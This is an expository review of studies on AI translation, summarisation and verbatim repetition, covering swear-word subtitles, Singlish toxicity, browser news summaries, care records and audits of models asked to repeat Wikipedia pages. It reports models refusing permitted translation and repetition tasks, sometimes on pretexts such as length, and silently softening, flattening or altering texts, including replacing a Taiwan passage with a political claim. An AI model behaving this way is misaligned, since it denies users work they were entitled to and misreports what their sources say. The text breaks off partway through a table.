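The results are quite different in Indonesian. *A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations* covers the films *Deadpool & Wolverine* and *The Menu* and uses the four categories described above. The professional subtitlers most often deleted the swearing, while ChatGPT most often translated it with an Indonesian taboo expression. Repeatedly refining the prompt made little difference to ChatGPT's choices.

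*Translation Techniques and Accuracy of Swear Words* (Marwah, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, found something similar when it compared ChatGPT with Netflix's Indonesian subtitles for 83 swear words in the series *The End of the F\*\*\*ing World*. Netflix translated "Cow shit" as "Kotoran sapi", a neutral term for cow dung, while ChatGPT used the vulgar "Tai sapi". Netflix shortened or dropped part of the meaning in 26 of the 83 cases. Two raters gave ChatGPT a higher average score for accuracy, 2.66 against 2.41.

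Marwah points out that the comparison is uneven because Netflix's subtitlers have to fit the text on the screen and follow rules about content. They may have deleted a swear word only because the line was too long. Softening is also common in human subtitles. In *Netflix No-Censorship Policy in Subtitling Taboo Language from English into Arabic*, Alsharhan (2020) found that nearly half of the taboo language was milder in the subtitles, despite Netflix's no-censorship policy.

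Researchers also disagree about which result is better. Those who studied the Disney+ subtitles credit the professionals with greater sensitivity to Indonesian norms and treat ChatGPT's retention of the swearing as a limitation, while those who studied the novel treat lost offensiveness as a failure. A streaming company can reasonably choose milder subtitles for its audience. But if the user has only asked for a translation, keeping the swearing is the faithful choice, and by that standard ChatGPT did better in Indonesian than the professionals.

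### Singlish, and the trouble with translating back

Singlish is the everyday English of Singapore, with many words from Malay, Hokkien and other languages. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted to translate rude and hateful Singlish posts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil without softening them. Such translations can be used to train and test software that moderates online forums.

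The researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to preserve rudeness and not to make the text more polite than the original. Their prompt also included examples of good translations, which volunteers had selected or written. This makes it a much fairer test of whether a model softens text against instructions than a bare request to paraphrase. The same model softened most taboo sentences in the English slur experiment.

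To choose among models, the researchers used back-translation. A model translates a Singlish sentence *s* into Tamil, say, and then translates the Tamil back into Singlish, giving a new sentence *ŝ*. A program converts both Singlish sentences into lists of numbers, *e*, and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (e_s · e_ŝ) ÷ (‖e_s‖ × ‖e_ŝ‖)

A score of 1, which the researchers write as 100, means that the program detects no difference. The method is attractive because it requires neither a correct translation for comparison nor someone who reads Tamil.

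They also asked people to rate 200 of the finished translations and the 20 reference translations the volunteers had settled on, from 1 to 5, for how well they conveyed the meaning and tone.

| Target language | Back-translation similarity | Human rating, GPT-4o-mini | Human rating, references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 77.10 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 80.14 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 80.54 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

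Tamil had the highest back-translation score and by far the lowest human rating. Raters described the Tamil output as often "overly sanitized or emotionally flat" even when the meaning was right, with softened insults and polite forms in place of rude ones. The comparison is inexact because the back-translation scores come from the 20 example sentences and the ratings from a different sample, but Tamil's high score did not reflect these problems.

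There are two likely reasons. Measures of this kind respond mainly to a sentence's topic, as they did in the essay experiments. A model translating back into Singlish may also restore rudeness that the Tamil had lost, because slang is typical of Singlish. A high back-translation score is therefore poor evidence that an insult survived translation into Tamil.

The Tamil ratings came from only two people, who tended to give low marks. Harsh raters should have marked down the references too, but those still scored 0.8 points higher. Tamil also lacks direct equivalents for much Singlish slang.

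Language models originally wrote nine of the 20 Tamil reference translations. Ge and colleagues also report that the volunteers, who worked in public-sector organisations, applied stricter moral limits when they wrote their own translations, so the human references may have softened the text too.

### Why the results differ

The target language probably explains much of the disagreement. Indonesian and Malay are closely related, and both have vulgar words that a model can readily use. ChatGPT kept the swearing in Indonesian, and GPT-4o-mini's Malay translations were rated as highly as the reference translations. Arabic subtitles normally use the formal written language, while people swear in dialect, so a faithful equivalent may look out of place on screen. A system trained on existing Arabic subtitles would also have learned from text that humans had already softened.

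A model can soften a translation because its command of the language is weak, as well as because it avoids rude words. If its training data included plenty of Tamil news but little verbal abuse in Tamil, it will handle the polite word better than the rude one.

A larger study from August 2026, *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift), offers some indirect support for this. Five models translated roughly 4,500 Urdu texts, many of them hateful, into English. Each model then classified the original and its own translation as hateful, offensive or normal. The two labels differed in 15.9% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31.6% for Qwen 2.5, with the other three models in between.

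These changes went in both directions, and some will have occurred because the model misinterpreted the Urdu when it classified the original, so they are not a count of softening. The researchers emphasise a measure of the opposite of softening, the share of texts that a model classified as normal in Urdu but harmful in English, which ranged from 2.4% to 9.9%.

In a small but more informative follow-up, the researchers replaced the translations of 125 texts with versions from Google Translate and from NLLB-200, an older Meta system that is weaker in Urdu. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified their own translations, between 9.6% and 14.4% of labels changed, compared with 12.0% to 15.2% for Google's translations and 19.2% to 24.8% for NLLB's. The weakest translator changed the most labels, and the range for the chatbots' own translations was slightly lower than Google's.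 It should have been higher if the chatbots had been quietly softening the hate speech much more than an ordinary translation service does.

The results also depend on the kind of text and the kind of offence. Many of the taboo passages in *Woman at Point Zero* describe bodies or violence, and the chatbots mostly translated these explicitly, even when they got details wrong. They weakened the passage with name-calling. Translating a film full of casual swearing is a different test, and so is translating hate speech. A model could easily keep "shit" but drop a slur, so an overall rate for "taboo language" may hide the most important distinction.

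The choice of model probably explains part of the variation, but the evidence is unclear. DeepSeek's version of the insult in the novel was milder than ChatGPT's. Ge and colleagues also thought GPT-4o-mini sanitised less than DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small version of Grok 3. But the studies of the novel and of the Disney+ films refer only to "ChatGPT", whose underlying model has changed many times.

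In two studies, prompts made less difference than one might expect. ChatGPT kept Indonesian swearing whether or not the researchers refined the request, and GPT-4o-mini produced tame Tamil despite an explicit instruction not to. Neither study shows that prompts are useless, but telling a model to be rude won't help much if it hasn't learned a suitably rude word.

### Open refusal

A model can also refuse to translate an offensive text. Researchers at Meta measured such refusals in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of whether translating online comments into English helps software find the toxic ones. Refusals were a practical problem because the software can't check a comment that the model won't translate.

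They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small general-purpose model with safety training, with a copy they had trained further on translation examples. A separate program, Minos, estimated the probability that each output was a refusal. The refusal rate was the share of outputs with a probability above 0.95.

The general model's refusal rates varied so much between languages that the researchers needed three scales to plot them. The copy trained for translation refused less often in all 17 languages. Its extra training used ordinary translation examples and was not meant to remove the model's safety training. This suggests that at least some of the refusals happened because the model reacted to the content of a comment instead of treating it as text to translate.

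Human reviewers checked a sample of the supposed refusals, up to 5% and at least ten per language. All of the German and Thai refusals were genuine, but only 75% of the Malayalam, 70% of the Ukrainian and 40% of the Arabic were. (The paper's text describes the Ukrainian result as perfect, but its table lists 70%.) The general model's measured refusal rate in Arabic may therefore be more than double the true rate. The translation-trained copy produced a valid translation of every comment in the sample, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

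*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models refused a related task, rewriting hateful English posts in inoffensive language. The rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% and depended heavily on the posts. Mixtral refused 3.7% of one collection and 32.5% of another, which named particular social groups much more often. Since the task was to make the posts less hateful, the refusals seem to have depended more on the words in a post than on what the user wanted done with them.

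A model that rarely refuses to translate can still silently soften a lot of text, as the slur experiment showed. Softening could even be why it rarely refuses, if training replaces refusals with bland translations.

*Translate, then Detect* provides a rough check on that possibility. It measured how well classifiers separated toxic comments from harmless ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Spanish, the best result was 0.92 on the original comments and 0.91 on English translations, which GPT-4o produced. For French and Italian, both figures were 0.88, again with GPT-4o translations. Each language had more than 8,000 comments, far more than any of the line-by-line studies used.

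These scores would have dropped if GPT-4o had turned a large share of the abuse into pleasantries. But they depend only on how the comments rank by toxicity. If GPT-4o translated every "you damn liar" as "you are not being honest" and left the harmless comments alone, the toxic comments could still rank above the harmless ones, and the scores might not change at all. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o did not remove hostility wholesale when translating from these languages, but it is little help in judging whether the translations were modestly softer.

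### Added toxicity

When companies that build translation systems test for offensive language, they mostly look for language the system has introduced. Meta's *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation models for 1,600 languages, calls toxicity "added" when a translation is more toxic than its source and "deleted" when it is less toxic. It describes both errors as critical but measures only added toxicity because, in the researchers' experience, users mind it more. That is understandable, since users who never see the original insult won't know to complain.

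To measure added toxicity, a classifier gives the source and the translation a raw score, *z*, which is higher for more toxic text. Some languages get higher scores than others even for harmless sentences, so the researchers subtract each language's average score for harmless text, *μ*:

added toxicity = (z_translation − μ_target language) − (z_source − μ_source language)

Suppose the Spanish furniture complaint scores 4 points above the average for harmless Spanish, and a softened English translation scores 1 point above the average for harmless English. The translation's added toxicity is 1 − 4 = −3. For a harmless sentence translated as an insult, the figure might be +3. The researchers flag a translation only if its added toxicity is above a threshold and the classifier gives it more than a 20% chance of being toxic. Softening lowers added toxicity, so the more a system softens the complaint,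 the less likely the test is to flag the translation.

They ran the test on four systems and 207 languages, and it flagged at most 1.1% of translations in either direction between English and the other languages. They concluded that the systems "reliably preserve the toxicity profile of source texts". That conclusion goes too far, because the source sentences came from a collection that professionals had written to be free of toxicity, so a system that deletes every insult could still get a perfect result. The paper concedes that this collection may be a poor one for provoking added toxicity, but it is also close to useless for detecting deleted toxicity.

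The formula itself would work. Someone would need to run it on offensive sentences, count the large negative values, and have people check a sample, since the classifier makes mistakes and may misjudge slang in less common languages.

Other large tests have the same gap. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) covers Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean but filters out profanity, insults and slurs. The filter removed 185 single-message examples, more offensive material than most of the line-by-line studies contain.

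Ordinary quality scores don't make up for this. Meta's researchers compared automatic scores with human judgements and found that the automatic scores measured register poorly. In one case, a system translated "Sorry man, I am going to Shirdi" into Swedish without the "man" or anything else to convey the informal tone. Human raters marked it very low, while the automatic scores were much higher than the researchers expected. A translation that dropped a "damn" would probably also score too high.

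### Who judged the translations, and whether anyone looked for a note

In the line-by-line studies, the researchers generally produced the machine translations themselves, so they knew which translation was which when they classified them. Knowing this can influence judgements about tone, where there is rarely one right answer. In the study of *Woman at Point Zero*, the researchers called Hetata's "small knife" for the pocketknife inaccurate but did not penalise it, while they counted DeepSeek's "dagger" as an error. "Dagger" is a worse translation, but a blinded rater might have marked both as errors.

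Most of these studies also cover only one book, one series, or one or two films, with 20 to 110 expressions. If a chatbot softened three of 20 expressions and a human softened one, the difference could easily be chance. The Urdu and toxicity-detection studies use thousands of texts but measure softening only indirectly. Nobody seems to have published a large, blinded comparison using the leading models of late 2026.

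The four categories also don't distinguish disclosed changes from silent ones. A toned-down translation counts as a euphemism whether or not the translator adds "I have toned this down" underneath. This matters a great deal for someone who pastes a letter into a chatbot, but less for subtitles, which have no room for a note.

Some test prompts even rule out a note. *Omnilingual MT*'s standard instruction for most of the general-purpose models asks for only the translation, "without any additional comments". Ge and colleagues instead had the model write a short analysis of each sentence's tone before translating it. A reader could have compared that analysis with the Tamil and noticed that the rudeness was missing, but the raters scored only the translations.

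## Comparisons of AI summaries with their sources

A milder tone is harder to interpret in a summary than in a translation. A translation that drops an insult is unfaithful, but a summary may omit it only to save space. Researchers therefore compare many summaries with their sources and look for losses that consistently shift the text in the same direction. The studies below cover requested summaries, although models also sometimes offer a summary when the user wanted the exact text.

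### Summaries in three web browsers

The largest comparison is an audit of the summary buttons built into web browsers. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 American outlets, of which five leaned left, five were centrist and five leaned right. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet, and requested a summary with the browser's default function, in a new conversation each time. All three browsers produced valid summaries of 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

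Because the researchers didn't write their own prompt, the results show what ordinary readers received. The companies' hidden instructions may have affected the summaries as much as the models did, so the results don't explain why the summaries turned out as they did.

The researchers considered including Breitbart and ZeroHedge but left them out because the browsers consistently declined to summarize those sites. Readers who get such a refusal at least know that they haven't received a summary. The exclusion also left the sample without two outlets whose articles would probably have been among the most partisan.

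To score accuracy, GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge had the highest average share of fully supported sentences (88.3%), followed by Comet (83.4%) and Chrome (76.6%). But Comet most often got every sentence right, in 42.1% of its summaries, compared with 25.3% for Edge and 12.1% for Chrome.

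Human annotators checked 880 sentences and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 94% of them. They judged 163 to be contradicted or unverifiable, but only nine of those contained a pure invention. The most common fault (51 cases) was attributing a claim or action to the wrong person, often because the summary had merged what two people said. Some of the other "unverifiable" sentences just added correct background information.

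### True in every sentence

These results are good, but like many faithfulness checks, this one doesn't measure what a summary leaves out. Suppose a buyer asks two chatbots to summarize a surveyor's report on a house.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Surveyor's report | "The kitchen is new. The garden is well kept. The roof leaks above both bedrooms. Two floor joists have rotted. The wiring is unsafe. The boiler is unsafe. A crack in the rear wall is widening. I advise against buying the house at this price." |
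| Summary A | "The kitchen is new and the garden is well kept. The roof leaks above the bedrooms. The report also covers the floors, wiring, boiler and rear wall, and gives advice on the price." |
| Summary B | "The surveyor advises against buying the house at this price. The roof leaks, the wiring and boiler are unsafe, floor joists have rotted and a crack is widening. The kitchen is new." |

Every sentence in summary A is true, but the summary keeps both good points and only one of the six bad ones. It mentions the floors, wiring, boiler and wall without saying what is wrong with them, and it describes the advice not to buy only as "gives advice on the price". Someone who read only this version would probably expect a decent house with a leaky roof.

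Summary B is one word shorter, so lack of space doesn't explain what A left out. Both summaries would get full marks on an accuracy check, but counting the good and bad points each one kept would distinguish them, preferably with more weight on the advice not to buy.

### Anger, fear and political slant

Xia and colleagues compared the tone of each summary with that of its article, rather than counting points. They used GPT-5.2 to rate the anger and the fear in every text as absent, moderate or strong, and to place each text on a five-point scale from far left to far right. A separate classifier labelled texts as negative or not negative.

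| Change from article to summary | Average | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Opposite change (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry article, less anger in summary | 56.1% | 73% | 53% | 42% | 2.3% |
| Negative article, summary not negative | 34.8% | 36% | 37% | 31% | 8.8% |
| Fearful article, less fear in summary | 21.2% | 27% | 20% | 17% | 11.7% |

The last column gives the share of articles without anger, negativity or fear whose summaries had some. GPT-5.2 found strong anger in 791 articles, but in only 249 of Comet's summaries, 118 of Chrome's and 37 of Edge's.

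For an average browser, about 4,600 articles became less angry and only about 130 calm ones became angry, a difference that random rating errors can't explain. The exact percentages are less certain, because the researchers hand-checked the tone ratings for only 25 articles and their 75 summaries. In that sample, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on 80% of the anger ratings and 74% of the fear ratings.

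Political slant also weakened in the summaries of 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, while 5.3% of neutral articles received slanted summaries. (The paper's overview gives the last figure as 2.6%, which seems to be the average of the leftward and rightward rates.) Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally, but Edge weakened the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and only 34% of left-leaning ones.

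### Articles for and against Republicans

The researchers also had GPT-5.2 label each text's stance toward each party as positive, neutral or negative. The results were much less even for Republicans than for Democrats.

| Stance of the article | Share with a more neutral summary |
|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 41.2% |
| Critical of Republicans | 22.6% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 34.9% |
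| Critical of Democrats | 33.3% |

All three browsers neutralised praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. The gap was widest in Edge (53% versus 24%) and narrowest in Comet (31% versus 20%).

Xia and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the articles themselves. They read 20 articles, five of each kind, along with all 60 summaries. Praise often came from framing, selective emphasis and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. Criticism was more often the substance of the article, so the summaries kept it. By this reasoning, summaries should also weaken praise of Democrats more than criticism of them, but they hardly did. It helps to explain this that criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, whereas articles critical of Republicans tended to be about nothing else. In the full sample, 27% of the articles critical of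 Democrats were also favourable to Republicans, but only 14% of those critical of Republicans were favourable to Democrats.

The explanation is plausible, but five articles of each kind are too few to show how much of the gap it explains. It also can't account for the differences between browsers, since they all summarized the same articles. The researchers think Edge may really be biased here. In one case, Comet reported an article's argument that it was misleading to blame Donald Trump for something. Edge wrote that the article "discusses whether" he was responsible and that it accused a critic of oversimplifying. Edge usually introduces its summaries as "clear, concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of those of pro-Democratic ones.

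The stance ratings cover praise, unlike the ratings of anger, fear and negativity, so they help distinguish softening from flattening. Praise of both parties faded at least as often as criticism, so for political stance, at least, the browsers seem to flatten articles rather than just soften them.

### Improvement or loss

Xia and colleagues mostly count these changes as improvements, and in their main chart they treat less anger and less slant as better. They point out that partisan news increases hostility between parties and that negative reporting drives some people away from news. Someone who only wants to know how a court ruled may well be better off with a summary that leaves out the outrage.

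A neutral summary may not be enough for someone who wants to know what the writer said. Nearly 1,000 of the articles consisted mainly of opinions or personal experiences, and a summary of an opinion column is not much use without the opinion. The researchers acknowledge part of this objection. Readers can tell from tone and emphasis how urgent a journalist thinks a story is, and can also see the journalist's bias more easily. A bland summary of a very partisan article might therefore make the article look more trustworthy than it is.

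The anger ratings can't settle this disagreement, because a summary can describe anger without sounding angry. "The columnist is furious about the ruling" and "The column discusses the ruling" are both calm sentences, but only the first conveys the columnist's anger. Both could be rated as less angry than the column. A better test would be to show people only the summary and ask them how angry they think the article was.

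Users who press a summary button have not asked for a neutral version. If a browser removes more of a source's slant than shortening requires and doesn't disclose this, it has silently altered the text, even if many readers would welcome the change. It is hard to determine how much of the slant has to be removed to shorten the text.

### Softening or shortening

Suppose an article has 30 sentences, three of them angry, and a summarizer picks six at random. It will miss all three angry ones about half the time. If 15 of the 30 are angry, it will miss them all less than 1% of the time. So the 56.1% could come mostly from shortening or mostly from softening, depending on how the anger is spread through the articles, which the audit did not measure.

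Some of the audit's results suggest that shortening contributes to the loss of emotion. Longer articles were more likely to lose anger and fear when summarized, as expected if their summaries have to discard more. But length made no clear difference to whether a negative article got a summary that wasn't negative.

Edge reduced the anger in 73% of the angry articles and Comet in only 42% of the same ones, which suggests that shortening isn't the whole explanation. But Edge's summaries might have been shorter, and the researchers' statistical comparison of the browsers' effects on anger accounted for the length of the article but not the length of the summary.

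The most useful addition would be human summaries of the same articles at the same length. If journalists' summaries lost anger in 50% of the angry articles, the browsers' rate would be only about six percentage points higher. At 20%, the gap would be about 36 points, and most of the browsers' loss would look avoidable. Journalists may soften articles too, as translators do, but their summaries would show ordinary practice. Summaries made of randomly chosen sentences would be easier to produce, and would show the effect of shortening without editorial judgement.

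### Product reviews and interviews

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, looked at praise as well as blame. Four models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a framing change whenever the two labels differed:

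framing-change rate = number of summaries whose label differs from the source's ÷ number of summaries

For the reviews, the rate was 14.5% to 16.0% with GPT-3.5 and two small Llama models, and 34.5% with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The most relevant changes went in the following directions, given as shares of all the reviews:

| Model | Positive to neutral | Neutral to positive | Negative to neutral | Neutral to negative |
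|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.2% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 21.2% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 0.8% |

Every model flattened sentiment, moving more reviews into neutral than out of it, from both the positive and the negative side. The numbers were larger for positive reviews, but this doesn't prove that the models weakened praise more than criticism. Online reviews tend to be positive, so there may have been more positive reviews to begin with.

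GPT-3.5 and the Llama models had higher rates for interviews (21.9% to 24.8%), while Phi-3-mini had a lower rate for them (26.2%). Except with Phi-3-mini, changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. GPT-3.5 turned 11.2% of the interviews from negative to neutral and 8.6% from neutral to negative. Many of these could be borderline interviews that GPT-4o-mini might have labelled either way.

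A changed label doesn't always mean a bad summary, either. In one of the paper's examples, a customer praises a tablet's apps and appearance, complains about its storage and battery, and says she is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary mentions good and bad points as well as the return, and a negative label seems reasonable when the customer is sending the product back.

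In the peer reviews of a later draft, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, one reviewer objected that summarizing always involves choosing what to emphasize, and that without human summaries nobody could tell whether the models did worse than people. The researchers agreed that their study could not answer that question, but argued that a summary of a customer review should keep the customer's judgement and that all parts of an interview matter equally. The senior reviewer accepted the point about customer reviews but not the one about interviews, saying that if every part mattered equally there would be no reason to summarize.

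The researchers also added two newer models in response to peer review, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. Averaged over product reviews and interviews, both changed the framing more often than any of the original four models. Gemma changed the framing of 26.5% of the product reviews and 41.9% of the interviews, and Qwen3 changed 27.8% and 45.9%. Including them raised the average across all models and both kinds of text from 21.86% to 26.42%, the figure in the published version (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025).

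UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* also describes a test of whether changed framing affects readers. In the test, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms, although the university describes the summary readers as 32% more likely to buy.

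However, the researchers deliberately chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. Only about 4% of the review summaries from the original four models did this. The more common change, from positive to neutral, would presumably make people less likely to buy. The experiment is good evidence that a large change in framing can affect a decision, but it doesn't show that AI summaries in general increase sales.

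### The same care record for a man and a woman

Another way to account for shortening is to compare two summaries that have been shortened equally. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) started with 617 descriptions of older people's needs that social workers wrote for a London council between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used Llama 3 to create a male and a female version of each, so that "Mrs Smith" with reduced mobility became "Mr Smith" with reduced mobility. A program checked that, apart from gendered words, the two versions had the same number of sentences, of the same length.

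Four models then summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Both versions contained the same facts and were summarized at the same length settings, so shortening alone can't explain a consistent difference between the summaries for men and women.

Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment and counted words related to topics such as physical and mental health. Rickman excluded one of the three sentiment programs because it scored otherwise identical source texts differently depending on the person's gender, and this bias could have looked like a bias in the summaries.

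Llama 3 8B's summaries showed no significant gender differences on any measure, but those by Gemma 7B, a Google model from 2024, showed clear ones. Gemma's summaries of men were more negative, focused more on health problems and described those problems more directly, while its summaries of women more often played down their needs. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary uses milder language may sound healthier and get less help.

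The study covers the wording of summaries, not the decisions social workers would base on them. It also measures only differences between men and women, so it would not show a problem if Llama 3 played down everyone's needs equally.

### When claims become stronger

AI summaries of scientific papers can broaden findings instead of softening them. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with their sources, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding, such as the hypothetical "62% of the patients who took the drug slept better."

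- A summary can drop the number and generalise about a whole group ("Patients on the drug slept better").
- It can change the past tense to the present, so that a result from one study sounds like a general truth ("62% of patients on the drug sleep better").
- It can turn the finding into advice ("Doctors should prescribe the drug for poor sleep").

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion. When the researchers asked only for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one. When they also told it to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. With the same change of prompt, the number also rose for GPT-4 Turbo, from 50 to 56, and for GPT-3.5, from 34 to 46.

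Claude models did best, and their summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so these rankings may have changed.

A change of tense is a fairly minor fault, and the researchers did not check whether the broader claims were justified. But unlike the browser audit, their study compared the models' summaries with human ones, which experts had written about the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, while the expert summaries were not. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

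Comparing odds makes a difference look larger than it is when the outcome is common. If 30% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little over twice as many. That gap is still large, and it shows that a summary can be short without overstating its source.

Shortening a text can remove both angry words and qualifications, so a summary can be calmer than its source but also more certain. Losing qualifications can even make a text harsher. Xia and colleagues examined articles whose summaries had become more fearful or negative, and found that the browsers had often condensed a criticism and dropped the context that moderated it. One MSNBC article had 20 paragraphs on a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks" from government savings, with detailed calculations and quotes from both sides. The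 summaries began by stating flatly that the checks were almost certainly not coming and had never been realistic.

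## Audits of verbatim repetition and political omission

Repeating a text, unlike summarizing or translating it, requires no cuts or new wording, so any difference between the source and the output is an alteration. This makes repetition the strictest test of fidelity. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that uses this test. Every two weeks, it sends the same texts to models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek and publishes the results on a website.

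The researchers started with 401 topics, such as gun policy and online dating, studied by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They added 20 topics that censors often suppress on the Chinese web, and found 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics. Each prompt consisted of "repeat after me:" followed by the English text of a page. DeepSeek also received a Chinese machine translation of every page.

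Wikipedia is a sensible choice because its style is neutral, so a model that refuses to repeat a page is probably reacting to the subject and not to swearing or a partisan tone. But neutral pages contain little anger or vulgarity for a model to soften, so the results show how models handle uncomfortable subjects and provide almost no evidence about whether they soften tone.

### How often the models refused

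The researchers also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags text for violence, sexual content and similar problems. The rates for summer 2025 were as follows.

| System | All pages | Pages on Chinese sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% |

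DeepSeek's overall rate is low mainly because few of the pages were about China. The 20 Chinese topics, which include "Censorship in China" and "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", had at most 200 pages in total but probably account for most of DeepSeek's refusals.

DeepSeek was also very consistent. Over several rounds of testing, it switched between refusing and repeating the same page on only seven pages in English and three in Chinese, compared with 173 pages for GPT-4.1. Many of DeepSeek's refusals were error messages reading "Content Exists Risk" instead of ordinary replies. Both patterns suggest a filter with fixed rules, although an outside test can't prove it.

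The fall in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 fits OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. However, almost all of the fall was in refusals that cited the length of the text, which made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those, the refusal rates would be about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5.

It is unclear how many of the refusals that cited length were really caused by it. One GPT-4.1 response described the page on the persecution of Uyghurs as "very long, detailed, and sensitive" and repeating it as impractical. The page is longer than about 97% of the others, but GPT-4.1 had repeated longer ones in more than 380 cases. From mid-August, the researchers cut any page refused as too long to its first 19,000 characters, roughly the median length, and tried again. This worked for some pages, so length was sometimes a real obstacle, but GPT-4.1 still described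 other shortened pages as too long.

GPT-5 gave different reasons. It wouldn't repeat the page "Tech bro" because it couldn't verify recent claims about real people, or the page on the "Weinstein effect" because the allegations there might be defamatory. Repeating a text doesn't mean vouching for it, just as translating a letter doesn't, though these worries would be reasonable if the model were making the claims itself. A model that treats repetition as assertion could have the same trouble with the furniture shop complaint, which accuses a real driver of lying. GPT-5 was also inconsistent, since it repeated many other pages about public figures and recent events.

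Refusal rates sometimes jumped without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's rate for pages on Israel's image abroad rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%. Dai and colleagues mention the war in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion pills as possible reasons, but acknowledge that they are speculating. Each topic had only about ten pages, so a few refusals could change the percentage sharply, and GPT-5's increase on abortion came from just two pages.

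### What the refusal rates leave out

Dai and colleagues identified refusals with lists of phrases, such as "I can't repeat" and "beyond my current scope". They called responses that failed to repeat the text but contained none of these phrases "non-explicit refusals", and left them out of the refusal rates. As with translation, a model that alters texts instead of refusing can therefore have a lower refusal rate.

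Suppose an older model is asked to repeat 1,000 pages verbatim. It refuses 39, silently alters 10 and repeats 951 faithfully. Its successor refuses only 12 but silently alters 60, so it repeats 928 faithfully. The refusal rate has fallen by more than two thirds, but users receive fewer faithful copies. The numbers of altered pages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 because the researchers didn't count them.

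The researchers came across the problem in a follow-up on abortion, when they asked GPT-4.1 to repeat the page "Abortion" another 100 times. It openly refused 88 times, and the other 12 times it did not openly refuse but still failed to repeat the page. It never produced the text, but the method behind the published rates would give a refusal rate of 88%, which would suggest that it succeeded 12 times. The model refused to repeat the page "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused to repeat "Skilled worker".

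DeepSeek refused at nearly the same rate in English and Chinese. When it didn't refuse, it was more likely to repeat the page word for word in English and to summarize the key points in Chinese, a difference that refusal rates alone don't show.

This gap in the evidence is frustrating because repetition is easy to check. Checking a translation takes a bilingual reader, but a simple program can compare a repeated text with its source and list every missing or changed sentence. The researchers had both texts for every page. They later built classifiers to find non-explicit refusals by their typical wording, but had to read hundreds of responses by hand and decided that adding the classifiers to the system wasn't worth the effort. Comparing the two texts directly would probably have taken less work, and would also have caught alterations with no typical wording.

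### Which of the alterations were silent

Dai and colleagues describe several kinds of non-explicit refusal. They differ a lot in how much the user can tell.

| What the model did | Did the user have notice of the change? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China" | No |
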